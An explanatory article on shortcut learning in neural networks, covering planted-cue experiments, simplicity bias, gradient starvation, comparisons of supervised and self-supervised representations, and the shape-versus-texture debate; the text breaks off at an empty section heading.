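# Shortcut learning, and how far supervised and self-supervised networks learn the same features

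## Shortcuts, labels and learning without labels

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to solve a task using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. The usual example is a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers) that identifies animals in photographs. If almost every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the network can score well by answering "cow" whenever the picture is mostly pasture, but it will then miss a cow on a beach.

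In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". For the third picture, also taken by the sea, the tags included "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are only an illustration, but the paper also reports a controlled test. The researchers trained a classifier on images from wildlife cameras at ten fixed sites, then tested it on new images from those sites and on images from nine other sites in the same region. It mislabelled 19% of the animal images from the old sites and 41% from the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar.

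In that test, as in most early reports of shortcuts, people had labeled every training image with the right answer. Researchers therefore suspected that the labels encouraged shortcuts. A network trained to produce the label "cow" can use anything that predicts it, and grass predicts it well. Would a network trained on the same photographs without labels avoid relying on grass?

### Four sets of decision rules

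A trained classifier implements a decision rule, which assigns an answer to every possible input. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) arrange these rules in four nested sets. The largest set contains all possible rules. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, and the third contains those that also pass an in-distribution test, which uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training data. The innermost set is the intended solution.

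Their toy problem makes this concrete. A small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures every star sits at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. Four candidate rules for answering "star" drop out at different points:

| Answer "star" if the picture... | Training pictures | Fresh pictures, same layout | Shapes in new positions |
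|---|---|---|---|
| contains a white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| matches a memorised training star | passes | fails | fails |
| has its object at top right or bottom left | passes | passes | fails |
| shows a star's outline | passes | passes | passes |

The network learned to rely on position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced to guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the cue it relies on no longer matches the right answer. The intended feature is the property that the designers wanted the model to use, in this case the outline. Telling the two apart requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples that differ systematically from the training data. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is given later is called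 distribution shift.

Testing on more pictures from the process that produced the training pictures cannot distinguish the position rule from the outline rule. Let P be that process, and let the error of a rule f be the probability that f(x) differs from the right answer y when the pair (x, y) comes from P. If two rules f and g agree on every picture that P can produce, they have equal errors under P and equal scores on any test set drawn from P, however large. The position rule and the outline rule agree on all of these pictures. They differ only on pictures from some other process Q, one that can put a star at the top left.

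Real cues rarely predict the label perfectly. If grass and cows go together in 95 of 100 images, a rule that uses only grass loses five points of accuracy on an in-distribution test. The loss looks like ordinary error because the score doesn't show that every mistake is on an image where grass and cows don't go together. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes how models that over-rely on shortcuts can be accurate on average but no better than random guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed.

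An out-of-distribution test exposes only the cues it varies. Moons in the toy data are smaller than stars, so a network could also classify the training images by counting white pixels. A test that randomises only the sizes rules out counting but not the position rule.

People, not the pictures, determine whether the outline is the right feature to use. Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly that the intended solution depends on the beholder. In the formal definition given by the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), people fix a task and decide which input features are relevant to it. Any correlation between another input feature and the target is spurious, and a shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey gives the example of a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds. A lake in the background is a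 spurious cue if people want the classifier to judge the bird, but if they want it to judge habitat from the same images, the lake becomes relevant and the plumage spurious. Human practice is not always the standard, since in medicine the aim may be a system that does better than people.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of shortcut learning. It proposes that a shortcut feature must be both easy for networks to learn and unreliable.

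Shortcuts are easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones of the same kind. An in-distribution test detects overfitting, and more data of the same kind usually reduces it. A network that relies on a shortcut passes that test, and more data of the same kind contains the same cue. Geirhos and colleagues therefore doubted that larger datasets would remove shortcuts. In August 2026, *Invisible Shortcuts* examined shortcuts in large general-purpose image collections and their potential to interfere with foundation models, the large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

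Shortcut learning has several older names. Many machine learning papers call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions but was responding to the faces of the people asking them. "Dataset bias" is the usual term in computer vision for systematic regularities in a collection of images, such as cows appearing on grass. "Spurious correlation" is the closest to a synonym, but Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the emphasis differs, with "spurious" often referring to features that get in through a poorly constructed dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model latches onto easily.

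### The cue and the learner

That difference of emphasis corresponds to two conditions for shortcut learning. The data must contain a cue that predicts the answer, and the learner must tend to use this cue instead of the intended feature.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes cues that come from the world from cues that come from sampling. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds do, so even a perfect sample would contain that correlation. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how the pictures were collected. A network can use either kind of cue as a shortcut, but it doesn't have to, because the bird is also in the picture.

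Inductive bias is everything apart from the data that makes a learner prefer one solution over another. Geirhos and colleagues include the architecture, the loss function (the number that training tries to make small) and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network). For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues also count the training data, but treating it separately makes it easier to ask whether a given remedy changes the data or the inductive bias.

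Hermann and colleagues measured how a cue's reliability, which they call predictivity, trades off against how easily it can be extracted, which they call availability. Their artificial data contained two hidden quantities. The core quantity indicated the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut quantity was no more reliable, but it contributed more to the input values, which made it more available. For each dataset they computed how much the statistically best classifier would rely on the shortcut, and counted only reliance beyond that as bias. When the two quantities were equally predictive, trained networks relied more on the shortcut. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive. In one setting, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong, the bias grew with the depth of the network. Linear models showed little bias, but a single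 hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

They repeated the experiment with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, using size as the measure of availability. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the colour of the larger shape even when the colour of the smaller one predicted the label better. A pasture usually covers more of a photograph than the cow does, so this preference is a plausible part of the explanation for the grass rule.

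*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a stronger correlation between the cue and the right answer makes the cue easier to learn as well as more useful. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* mathematically analyzes a two-layer network on a task where the right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. The data also contain a simple cue that is informative by itself. During training, this cue competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. The paper proves that the cue must come to dominate when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. The network is very small and the task is artificial, but the result shows that a network can lose a feature it had begun to learn.

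### Training with and without labels

Supervised learning trains a model to reproduce labels that people have attached to the examples. The network guesses the label of an image, the loss function measures how far the guess is from the actual label, and the optimiser adjusts the network to reduce that loss. Geirhos and colleagues say that with the usual loss, learning tends to stop once the network has a simple predictor that works.

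Self-supervised learning trains a model without human labels, on a task whose right answers come from the data itself. The cycle of guess, loss and adjustment is the same as in training with labels. The survey *Self-supervised Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as predicting part of the data from other parts. In next-word prediction, the method behind the GPT language models, the network reads the beginning of a text and predicts the next word. In masked prediction, which the language model BERT uses, the training program hides some words and the network fills them in from the words on both sides. Given "I like ___ apples", it should answer something like "eating". The same can be done with images, by hiding regions instead of words.

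Early self-supervised work on images trained networks on made-up puzzles called pretext tasks, such as predicting how far a photograph had been rotated or putting shuffled tiles back in order. The answers themselves didn't matter, but researchers hoped that a network would have to learn about objects to solve the puzzles.

Contrastive learning, the form most relevant to what follows, also begins by altering images. The training program makes two copies of each photograph and alters each copy at random, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. These alterations are called augmentations. The network converts each copy to a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for copies of the same photograph more similar and the lists for different photographs less similar. SimCLR is a well-known example. The related methods BYOL and SimSiam only make the lists for copies of the same photograph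 more similar. Liu and colleagues still classify them as contrastive learning, but Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, put them in a separate family called self-distillation.

A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input at a given layer, a layer being one stage of its calculations. A network trained only to match altered copies of photographs cannot name the animal in a photograph. To find out whether its representation separates cows from camels, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on top of the representation. For a representation z and a class k, the probe computes a score w_k · z + b_k, a weighted sum plus a constant. The class with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Training changes only the weights w and the constants b, and the network itself stays frozen.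 *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the probe as a tool for examining the layers of supervised networks, and found that the classes became easier to separate with a straight boundary at each successive layer.

A probe can only use information that the representation retains. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer is responsible for shortcut learning. Shallow layers mostly contributed by encoding the shortcut cue, and deep layers mostly by losing the intended feature.

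### Why people expected better without labels

Liu and colleagues listed spurious correlations among the weaknesses of supervised learning and presented self-supervision as a promising alternative. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) give the fullest statement of the reasoning in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*. A supervised objective is driven by the target, so if grass and cow shape predict the label equally well, learning either one is enough and the objective does not reward learning both. Label-free objectives are driven by the input, so they favour a representation that keeps as much information about the image as possible, including the animal's shape, whether or not any label depends on it.

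This argument is reasonable but weaker than it seems, because a representation that captures everything in the photograph also captures the grass. Fitting the probe still requires labels, and if the labelled cows all stand on grass, the probe may rely on the grass. Removing labels also changes only one part of the inductive bias. The architecture, optimiser and photographs usually stay the same. The argument therefore depends on the loss function mattering more than these other factors.

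A more direct problem is that a task built from the data can have shortcuts of its own. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict which of eight possible positions one patch of a photograph occupied relative to another. They expected this to require recognising objects and their parts. They left gaps between the patches and shifted them at random so that the network could not find the answer by matching lines across a boundary. The network still had another shortcut, because camera lenses focus colours slightly differently, which leaves faint green and magenta fringes that vary across the frame. A network can use these fringes to work out where on the lens each patch came from, and then easily compare the two locations to get the relative position.

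In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) deliberately introduced a shortcut into a rotation task on small photographs by adding a tiny arrow that revealed the orientation. A probe for the ten object classes reached 81.8% accuracy on representations learned from clean images, but only 17.8% on those learned with the arrow. They also point out that nobody can say in advance which easy cues are unwanted, because the later task is unknown during training. For example, a watermark is a nuisance for object recognition, but a watermark detector needs it.

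Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar example from text. BERT is trained on unlabelled text before any labelled task, but on a dataset of arguments it still learned to use the word "not" as a cue, which was enough to beat chance.

### Three meanings of "the same features"

Whether training without labels helps depends partly on how similar supervised and self-supervised networks are, and they can be similar in different ways. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) reported in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* that the two kinds make much the same errors, which is a similarity in behaviour. Two networks might also share an internal geometry, so that inputs close together in one representation are close together in the other. Or they might rely on the same cue, so that removing or reversing it changes the answers of both. People call all of these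 "learning the same features", but none of them implies another.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues refutes most of the supposed implications. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training data, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane, so either half was enough to predict the label. In the out-of-distribution data, the halves were paired at random. They trained one supervised network and three self-supervised ones on the training data, froze them, and fitted probes.

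The researchers' figures imply that a probe fitted on the original pairs had about 51% accuracy on the photograph for both kinds of network, which is close to chance, and 98% or better on the digit. Both kinds of classifier relied on the digit, so their mistakes about the photograph fell on nearly the same images, the ones with a mismatched digit. The researchers then fitted a new probe on randomly paired images. Its accuracy on the photograph was 86.1% with the self-supervised representations and 51.5% with the supervised one. Cars and planes were separated in the self-supervised representations but hardly separable in the supervised one. Networks can therefore make the same mistakes and rely on the same cue even when their representations contain different information.

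The self-supervised networks also show that the converse is false, since identical internal geometry guarantees neither the same cue nor the same mistakes. Each network had two probes on the same frozen representation, so the geometry was identical, yet one probe relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, and they failed on different images. One counterexample is enough to disprove the implication, but the dataset is a toy with a perfect correlation, so it is little evidence of how often such cases arise in practice.

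Two classifiers can make the same mistakes while using different cues. If one answers "cow" when it detects grass and another when it detects a fence, both will miss a cow on a beach that has neither, and their errors would match perfectly on a test set of such images. Classifiers that use the same broad cue can also make different mistakes. If both rely on the ground, but one detects the green colour of grass and the other the fine texture of its blades, they will disagree about a green tarpaulin and about a pasture that has turned yellow.

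## Experiments that plant a cue in the training data

Nobody knows exactly how often grass in a photograph correctly indicates a cow, how easily a network can detect the grass, or what other cues appear with it. An experimenter who creates the cue can set all three in advance. The experimenter adds a cue that predicts the label, trains a network, and then tests it on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

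*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* includes a typical example, Patched-MNIST, which is built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In the training images, a patch of three by three pixels appears in the corner of 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones. In the test images, the patch is equally common in both classes, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A network that uses only the patch scores 95% on data like the training data and 50% on the balanced test, while a network that uses only the digit does equally well on both.

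A natural dataset rarely isolates a single cue this cleanly. The wildlife classifier of Beery and colleagues made twice as many mistakes at new camera sites, but those sites differed from the old ones in many ways. The investigator also has to think of the right cue to test. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from comparative psychology in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by slight differences in colour, until someone controlled for the smell of the paint and the ability disappeared.

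As a control, the experimenter can train the same network on the same number of examples without the planted cue and see whether it learns the intended feature. If it does, neither a shortage of data nor the difficulty of the feature can fully explain why the network ignores that feature when the cue is present.

### Stars, moons and single pixels

The stars and moons from the previous section are the simplest example. Geirhos and colleagues used a three-layer fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. Location is a very simple property for such a network, which can add up the brightness in the top right and bottom left, subtract the brightness in the other two corners, and get the answer from the sign of the result. No such sum identifies an outline, because a star lights up different pixels whenever it moves. This is probably why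 the network learned location instead.

A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because its filters ignore position, but it could still have used the shortcut of counting white pixels. The same pictures and labels can therefore lead to different rules in different architectures.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, made the cue as small as a digital image allows. Their aim was to protect personal pictures from unauthorised use, by altering them so that a network trained on them learns nothing useful. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels on a side. For each class they chose one position and one colour, and gave that pixel that colour in every training image of the class. A search through 8,192 combinations found the pixel that differed most, and most consistently, from what the images of the class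 had contained there. They then tested the trained networks on ordinary images without the pixel:

| Network | Accuracy after training on clean images | Accuracy after training with the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| CVT-7-4 | 87.46% | 18.21% |
| CCT-7-3×1 | 88.98% | 17.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10% | 11.45% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08% | 12.76% |

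Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. CVT and CCT are small vision transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another, and the other four are convolutional networks. LeNet-5, the least accurate network on clean images, kept the most accuracy.

A low score after the pixel is removed shows that the network needed the pixel, but not how the network used it. Wu and colleagues therefore also moved the pixels onto images of other classes and counted how often a ResNet-18 predicted the class associated with the pixel. The network trained with the pixels did this for 72.43% of the images, compared with 9.82% for one trained on clean images. The network trained on clean images also classified 99.52% of the training images correctly with the pixels in their original places, which shows that the photographs were still usable.

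A convolutional network's filters ignore position, but the network may not need to know where a pixel is to use one planted at a fixed position. A filter that responds to a lone pixel of an extreme colour works anywhere in the image. The search allowed eight colours for ten classes, so colour alone can identify most classes, but not all. The experiment doesn't show whether the network uses the pixel's position or just its colour.

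Wu and colleagues also took a ResNet-18 that had already learned CIFAR-10 from clean images and continued its training on images with the pixel. It too ended up failing on clean images, even though it had learned the intended features first.

### Which feature survives when several would do

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) compared features whose difficulty they could state exactly. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If one class has negative values and the other has positive values, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

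One of their datasets had 50 of these features, one linear and 49 with five bands, and each was enough on its own to predict every label. After training, the researchers replaced one group of features at a time with values from other randomly chosen examples, which breaks the link to the label but keeps the values realistic. They then measured how well the network's scores still separated the two classes, where 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear feature gave 0.5, while shuffling all 49 banded features gave 1.0 and hardly changed the scores.

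The fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the linear feature, although each of the 49 banded features was also sufficient. Raising the number of banded features to 249 made no difference. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy.

They repeated the test with images that put a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Shi and colleagues later used the same kind of design to compare training with and without labels.

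The most surprising result is that the networks again used only the linear feature, even when it was less reliable than the others. Shah and colleagues added noise so that the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, could still give 100%. The networks reached about 95% on new data from the same distribution, five points below what the other features allowed, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to 49.8%. The researchers had searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the best training settings.

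When one cue is much easier to learn than the rest, different networks can all rely on it without having much else in common. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small alteration that would fool a trained network on any input. In the data with one linear feature and 49 five-band features, 99.6% of this alteration fell on the linear feature, and the alteration was essentially the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The averaged predictions of several independently trained networks did not depend on the five-band features either.

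Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined networks' representations instead of their outputs. Each image showed one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. The researchers made two of these properties perfectly correlated, so that, for example, every triangle was red. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks, to predict a label that could be determined from either property. Then they froze the networks and fitted linear probes to the representations.

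When two properties both predicted every label, the probes always recovered one much better than the other. They recovered colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. The ranking was the same in untrained networks with random weights, and training mostly strengthened the properties that were already easy to recover. In some layers of AlexNet, the less recoverable property became even harder to recover than it had been before training, although it predicted the labels just as well.

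In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen made one property perfectly predictive of the label and varied how strongly a second property correlated with it. The trained networks' representations held less information about the second property than an untrained network's did. The size of this reduction barely depended on the correlation until the correlation became very high.

Probes could often still partly recover the losing properties. Shah and colleagues had found that the hard features had no influence on their networks' outputs. Both findings can be true of the same network, because a representation can contain information that does not affect the output.

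### Reliability against ease

These experiments are most informative when the feature that is easier to learn is also the less reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The second half carried a hard feature that depends on whether two values differ, which no weighted sum of the inputs can extract. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did, from 50% to 100%. A five-layer network relied more on the easy feature than the hard one even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

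In this task the easy feature is simpler to compute. The later experiments by Hermann and colleagues on predictivity and availability show that a much more superficial difference is enough. They built each input as

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where z_s and z_c are the hidden shortcut and core quantities, w_s and w_c are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each quantity shows up in the input. Each quantity varies around a positive value for one class and a negative value for the other. For a predictivity of 90% these centres are about +1.28 and −1.28. Multiplying a quantity by 64 adds no information about the label, since a network could simply divide by 64. Any reliance that comes from the amplification is therefore a property of the learner.

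Hermann and colleagues tested each trained network on 900 points in an even grid of the two quantities. They defined its reliance on the shortcut as how closely its answers followed the sign of the shortcut quantity minus how closely they followed the sign of the core quantity. The network's bias is its reliance minus that of the statistically best classifier, and lies between −1 and +1. In one example network, trained with an amplified but less predictive shortcut, the bias was 0.53.

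The same paper gives a possible theoretical explanation for why linear models were nearly unbiased in the experiments and nonlinear ones were not. Hermann and colleagues prove that very wide two-layer networks are biased towards the more available feature if they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, but not if they are linear. The proof assumes that the examples of each class lie close together, and it uses an approximation to the ReLU network. It supports the experimental results but would not be convincing without them.

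### How the easy cue crowds out the hard one

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. A cue that is strong in the input, or that the network can detect with only a weighted sum, reduces the loss quickly. The network's answers on the training data are then nearly right, and because the size of the corrections depends on how wrong the answers still are, only small corrections remain for learning the harder feature.

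A logistic model with two features illustrates the effect, using made-up numbers. The easy feature is +2 for every cow and −2 for every camel, and the hard feature is +0.5 for every cow and −0.5 for every camel. The model multiplies the features by weights w_E and w_H, adds the results to get a score s, and gives the probability of "cow" as 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For a cow, the error is 1 minus this probability, and each training step adds error × feature value to each weight (with a step size of 1). Camels lead to the same changes because their errors and feature values both have the opposite sign.

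Both weights start at zero, so the error is 0.5. The first step raises w_E by 0.5 × 2 = 1 and w_H by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score for a cow is now 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.125, which means a probability of 0.89 and an error of 0.11. In the second step, w_H rises by only about 0.05. The table compares this with a model that has only the hard feature:

| Steps | Error, both features | w_H, both features | Error, hard feature only | w_H, hard feature only |
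|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 6.3 |

After 100 steps, the hard feature has about a ninth of the weight it would have had without the easy one. If the two features then indicate different labels for an example, the model assigns a probability above 99% to the easy feature's label.

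Real cues have exceptions, which help the model keep learning a harder cue. Suppose the easy cue is right in 95 of 100 images and the hard cue in all of them. When the model gives 95% probability to whichever class the easy cue indicates, the 95 ordinary images have an error of 0.05 each and the 5 exceptions an error of 0.95 each. The total error is 4.75 + 4.75 = 9.5, down from 50 at the start of training. The two groups now push the easy cue's weight equally in opposite directions, so it stops growing. Both groups still push the hard cue's weight up, but about a fifth as strongly as at the start.

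In a model this simple, sufficient training shifts the weight to the hard cue, because nothing else can account for the exceptions. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions, which leaves very little error for it to learn from. This seems to have happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the noisy linear feature. Their networks got 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples right, although the only feature they used could account for 95%, and their accuracy on new examples fell back to about 95%.

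Some features are also at a disadvantage from the first training step. Shah and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer on data with a linear feature and a three-band feature, in which one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 and +1. At the start, the corrections from examples at −1 and +1 largely cancel, so the weights on the three-band feature have no clear direction in which to grow. They proved that after a fixed number of steps, the error on new data is tiny, while the weights on the three-band feature have hardly changed from their random starting values. The weights on the linear feature are then larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

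People often call this effect gradient starvation. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Pezeshki and colleagues in which networks trained to minimise the usual classification loss learned only some of the predictive features, but they object that its measure of a feature's strength combines how reliably the feature predicts the label with how easily a network can extract it.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes the order of learning more exactly, for very wide networks with a squared loss. There the training error splits into independent components, and the component for feature i shrinks over time t as

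error_i(t) = error_i(0) × e^(−ηλ_i t)

where η is the learning rate and λ_i is a number that says how strongly the network responds to that feature. If λ is ten times larger for the patch than for the digit shape, then by the time the patch component is down to 1%, the shape component is still at 63%. But these components don't interact, so the formula explains why the easy cue comes first and not why the hard one would stay unlearned.

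The paper analyses what remains after training in linear networks, using data that fall into clusters. In the simplest case, the weight on a cluster's direction is πm/(V + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and V is the average spread within clusters. With m = 1 and V = 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. With much tighter clusters, say V = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The majority cue therefore dominates only when the examples within clusters are spread out, as they are in real data. These weights are also the best fit a linear model can make to such data, so Hermann and colleagues would not count the majority cue's dominance as bias. The same behaviour can be explained partly by which features help fit the data and partly by the learner's own preferences.

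### Training as a game between examples

These accounts treat the training set as a whole, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* considers the correction that each training example makes to the weights. It assumes that the network contains two separate subnetworks, one that recognises the core feature and one that recognises the shortcut. Each example is a player with two strategies, which are to strengthen mainly the first subnetwork or mainly the second. The payoff is the drop in that example's loss. The strategy with the higher payoff gains examples in the next round, and occasionally an example switches at random.

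A strategy has a higher payoff when many other examples also follow it, because the whole network moves in that direction. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which all examples strengthen the core subnetwork and one in which all strengthen the shortcut. If the shortcut had a head start, it can remain the safer strategy in a mixed population even when the core equilibrium has the higher payoff. This is a coordination problem, because no example gains by switching alone, even though all would gain by switching together.

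In this model, the equilibrium the population reaches depends on how training groups the examples. The population settles on the shortcut when every step uses the whole training set, and on the core feature when each step uses a small random batch. A plausible explanation is that random batches sometimes contain many examples that follow the core strategy, and the strategy succeeds in those batches. Noise in the images, by contrast, favours the shortcut.

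One experiment trained a network on coloured MNIST digits whose colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the images and digit class for 16.61%, and the network learned colour first. After training on the whole set at once, the corrections from individual examples still grouped by colour, but after training in batches of 128 they grouped by digit class.

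The accuracies are less informative. On an in-distribution test, they were 97.10% for the whole set and 98.06% for small batches. Colour alone would give about 90%, so both networks clearly used the digits as well, but a one-point difference on such a test is weak evidence of what would happen if the colours changed.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments if it is read as a general rule. Wu and colleagues trained most of their networks in batches of 128, and Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search for better settings, yet in both cases the networks relied entirely on the easy cue. Perhaps the randomness of small batches helps only when the network has already begun to learn the core feature, as the game-theoretic model assumes. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained may never have begun to learn the harder features. The mathematics gives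 this explanation some support, since *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* warns that a strong early lead for the shortcut is difficult to reverse.

### From planted cues to real ones

The experimenter chooses how reliable and how strong a planted cue is. Such experiments can show that a network follows an easy cue that is right 80% of the time over a hard one that is right 90% of the time, but no number of them can show how many real datasets contain such a pair. Shah and colleagues explicitly present the claim that their findings hold more widely as only a conjecture.

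Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work on simplicity bias used partly artificial data because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. In the images of digits and cars, each feature is whatever is in the top or bottom half, so it can be shuffled separately. A photograph of a cow can't be divided this way, because the animal's shape, its colour and the ground overlap and depend on each other. It also isn't obvious how many straight cuts any of them would need.

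Even the ranking of cues may not carry over from drawn images to photographs. Networks trained on Hermann and Lampinen's images favoured shape over texture, whereas networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to favour texture. How easily a network learns a property depends on how the images present it, so an experimenter who draws the images also partly decides which cue will be easy to learn. Hermann and colleagues partly closed this gap by altering naturalistic images. They found that networks in practical use can also depend on non-core features more than the predictive value of those features justifies, and that making such features more available increases the dependence.

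All of the networks in this section were trained with labels, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* states that its analysis covers only supervised learning. The argument that an easy cue uses up the error signal applies only if the cue can reduce the loss almost by itself. A reliable enough cue can do this when the task is to predict labels. When the task is built from the images themselves, whether a cue can do this depends on the task, although one feature can also suppress another in contrastive learning.

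## Behavioural tests of cues and errors

Experimenters have to plant a cue before training. Once a network has been trained on ordinary photographs, they have to alter the test images and infer from its answers which cues it uses. These tests don't require access to the network's weights, so experimenters can give the same images to a supervised network, a self-supervised network with a linear probe, and a person.

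Most of the networks in these tests were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Few people could choose among 1,000 classes, some of which are single breeds of dog, so the human experiments offer 16 everyday categories such as dog, chair and airplane. To compare a network with people, experimenters usually average its probabilities for the ImageNet classes within each category and take the category with the highest average as its answer.

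### Outline against texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made images in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) describes the experiment, in which each person and each network classified 1,280 of these cue-conflict images. The people saw each image for 200 milliseconds.

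The usual score for this test is the shape bias, S / (S + T), where S is the number of images for which a classifier gives the outline's category and T is the number for which it gives the texture's category. A network that follows the outline 400 times and the texture 600 times has a shape bias of 40%, whatever it answered for the other 280 images. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that a classifier can get a high shape bias by following the outline on a few images and giving neither category on all the others.

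People have a shape bias of about 96%. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture, and the 2019 paper concluded that they have a texture bias, a tendency to classify an image by its surface pattern when pattern and outline disagree. Many researchers came to see this as large-scale shortcut learning. Fur, scales and feathers are enough to tell most animals apart in photographs, so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning outlines.

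Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that conclusion (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They have three objections to how the test was built:

- The transferred "texture" contains more than texture. Style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of contour, so a boat painted with the texture of a chair still contains recognisable bits of chair.
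- The texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the outline occurs only once. A convolutional network combines evidence from all positions, so the texture's category has a stronger signal.
- The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each category. This may have steered them towards the outline when they were unsure.

Burgert and colleagues' more basic objection is that a forced choice measures which cue a network prefers, not how much it relies on that cue. A network may follow texture when cues conflict because texture is more prominent, yet lose very little accuracy on ordinary photographs when texture is removed.

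### Removing one cue at a time

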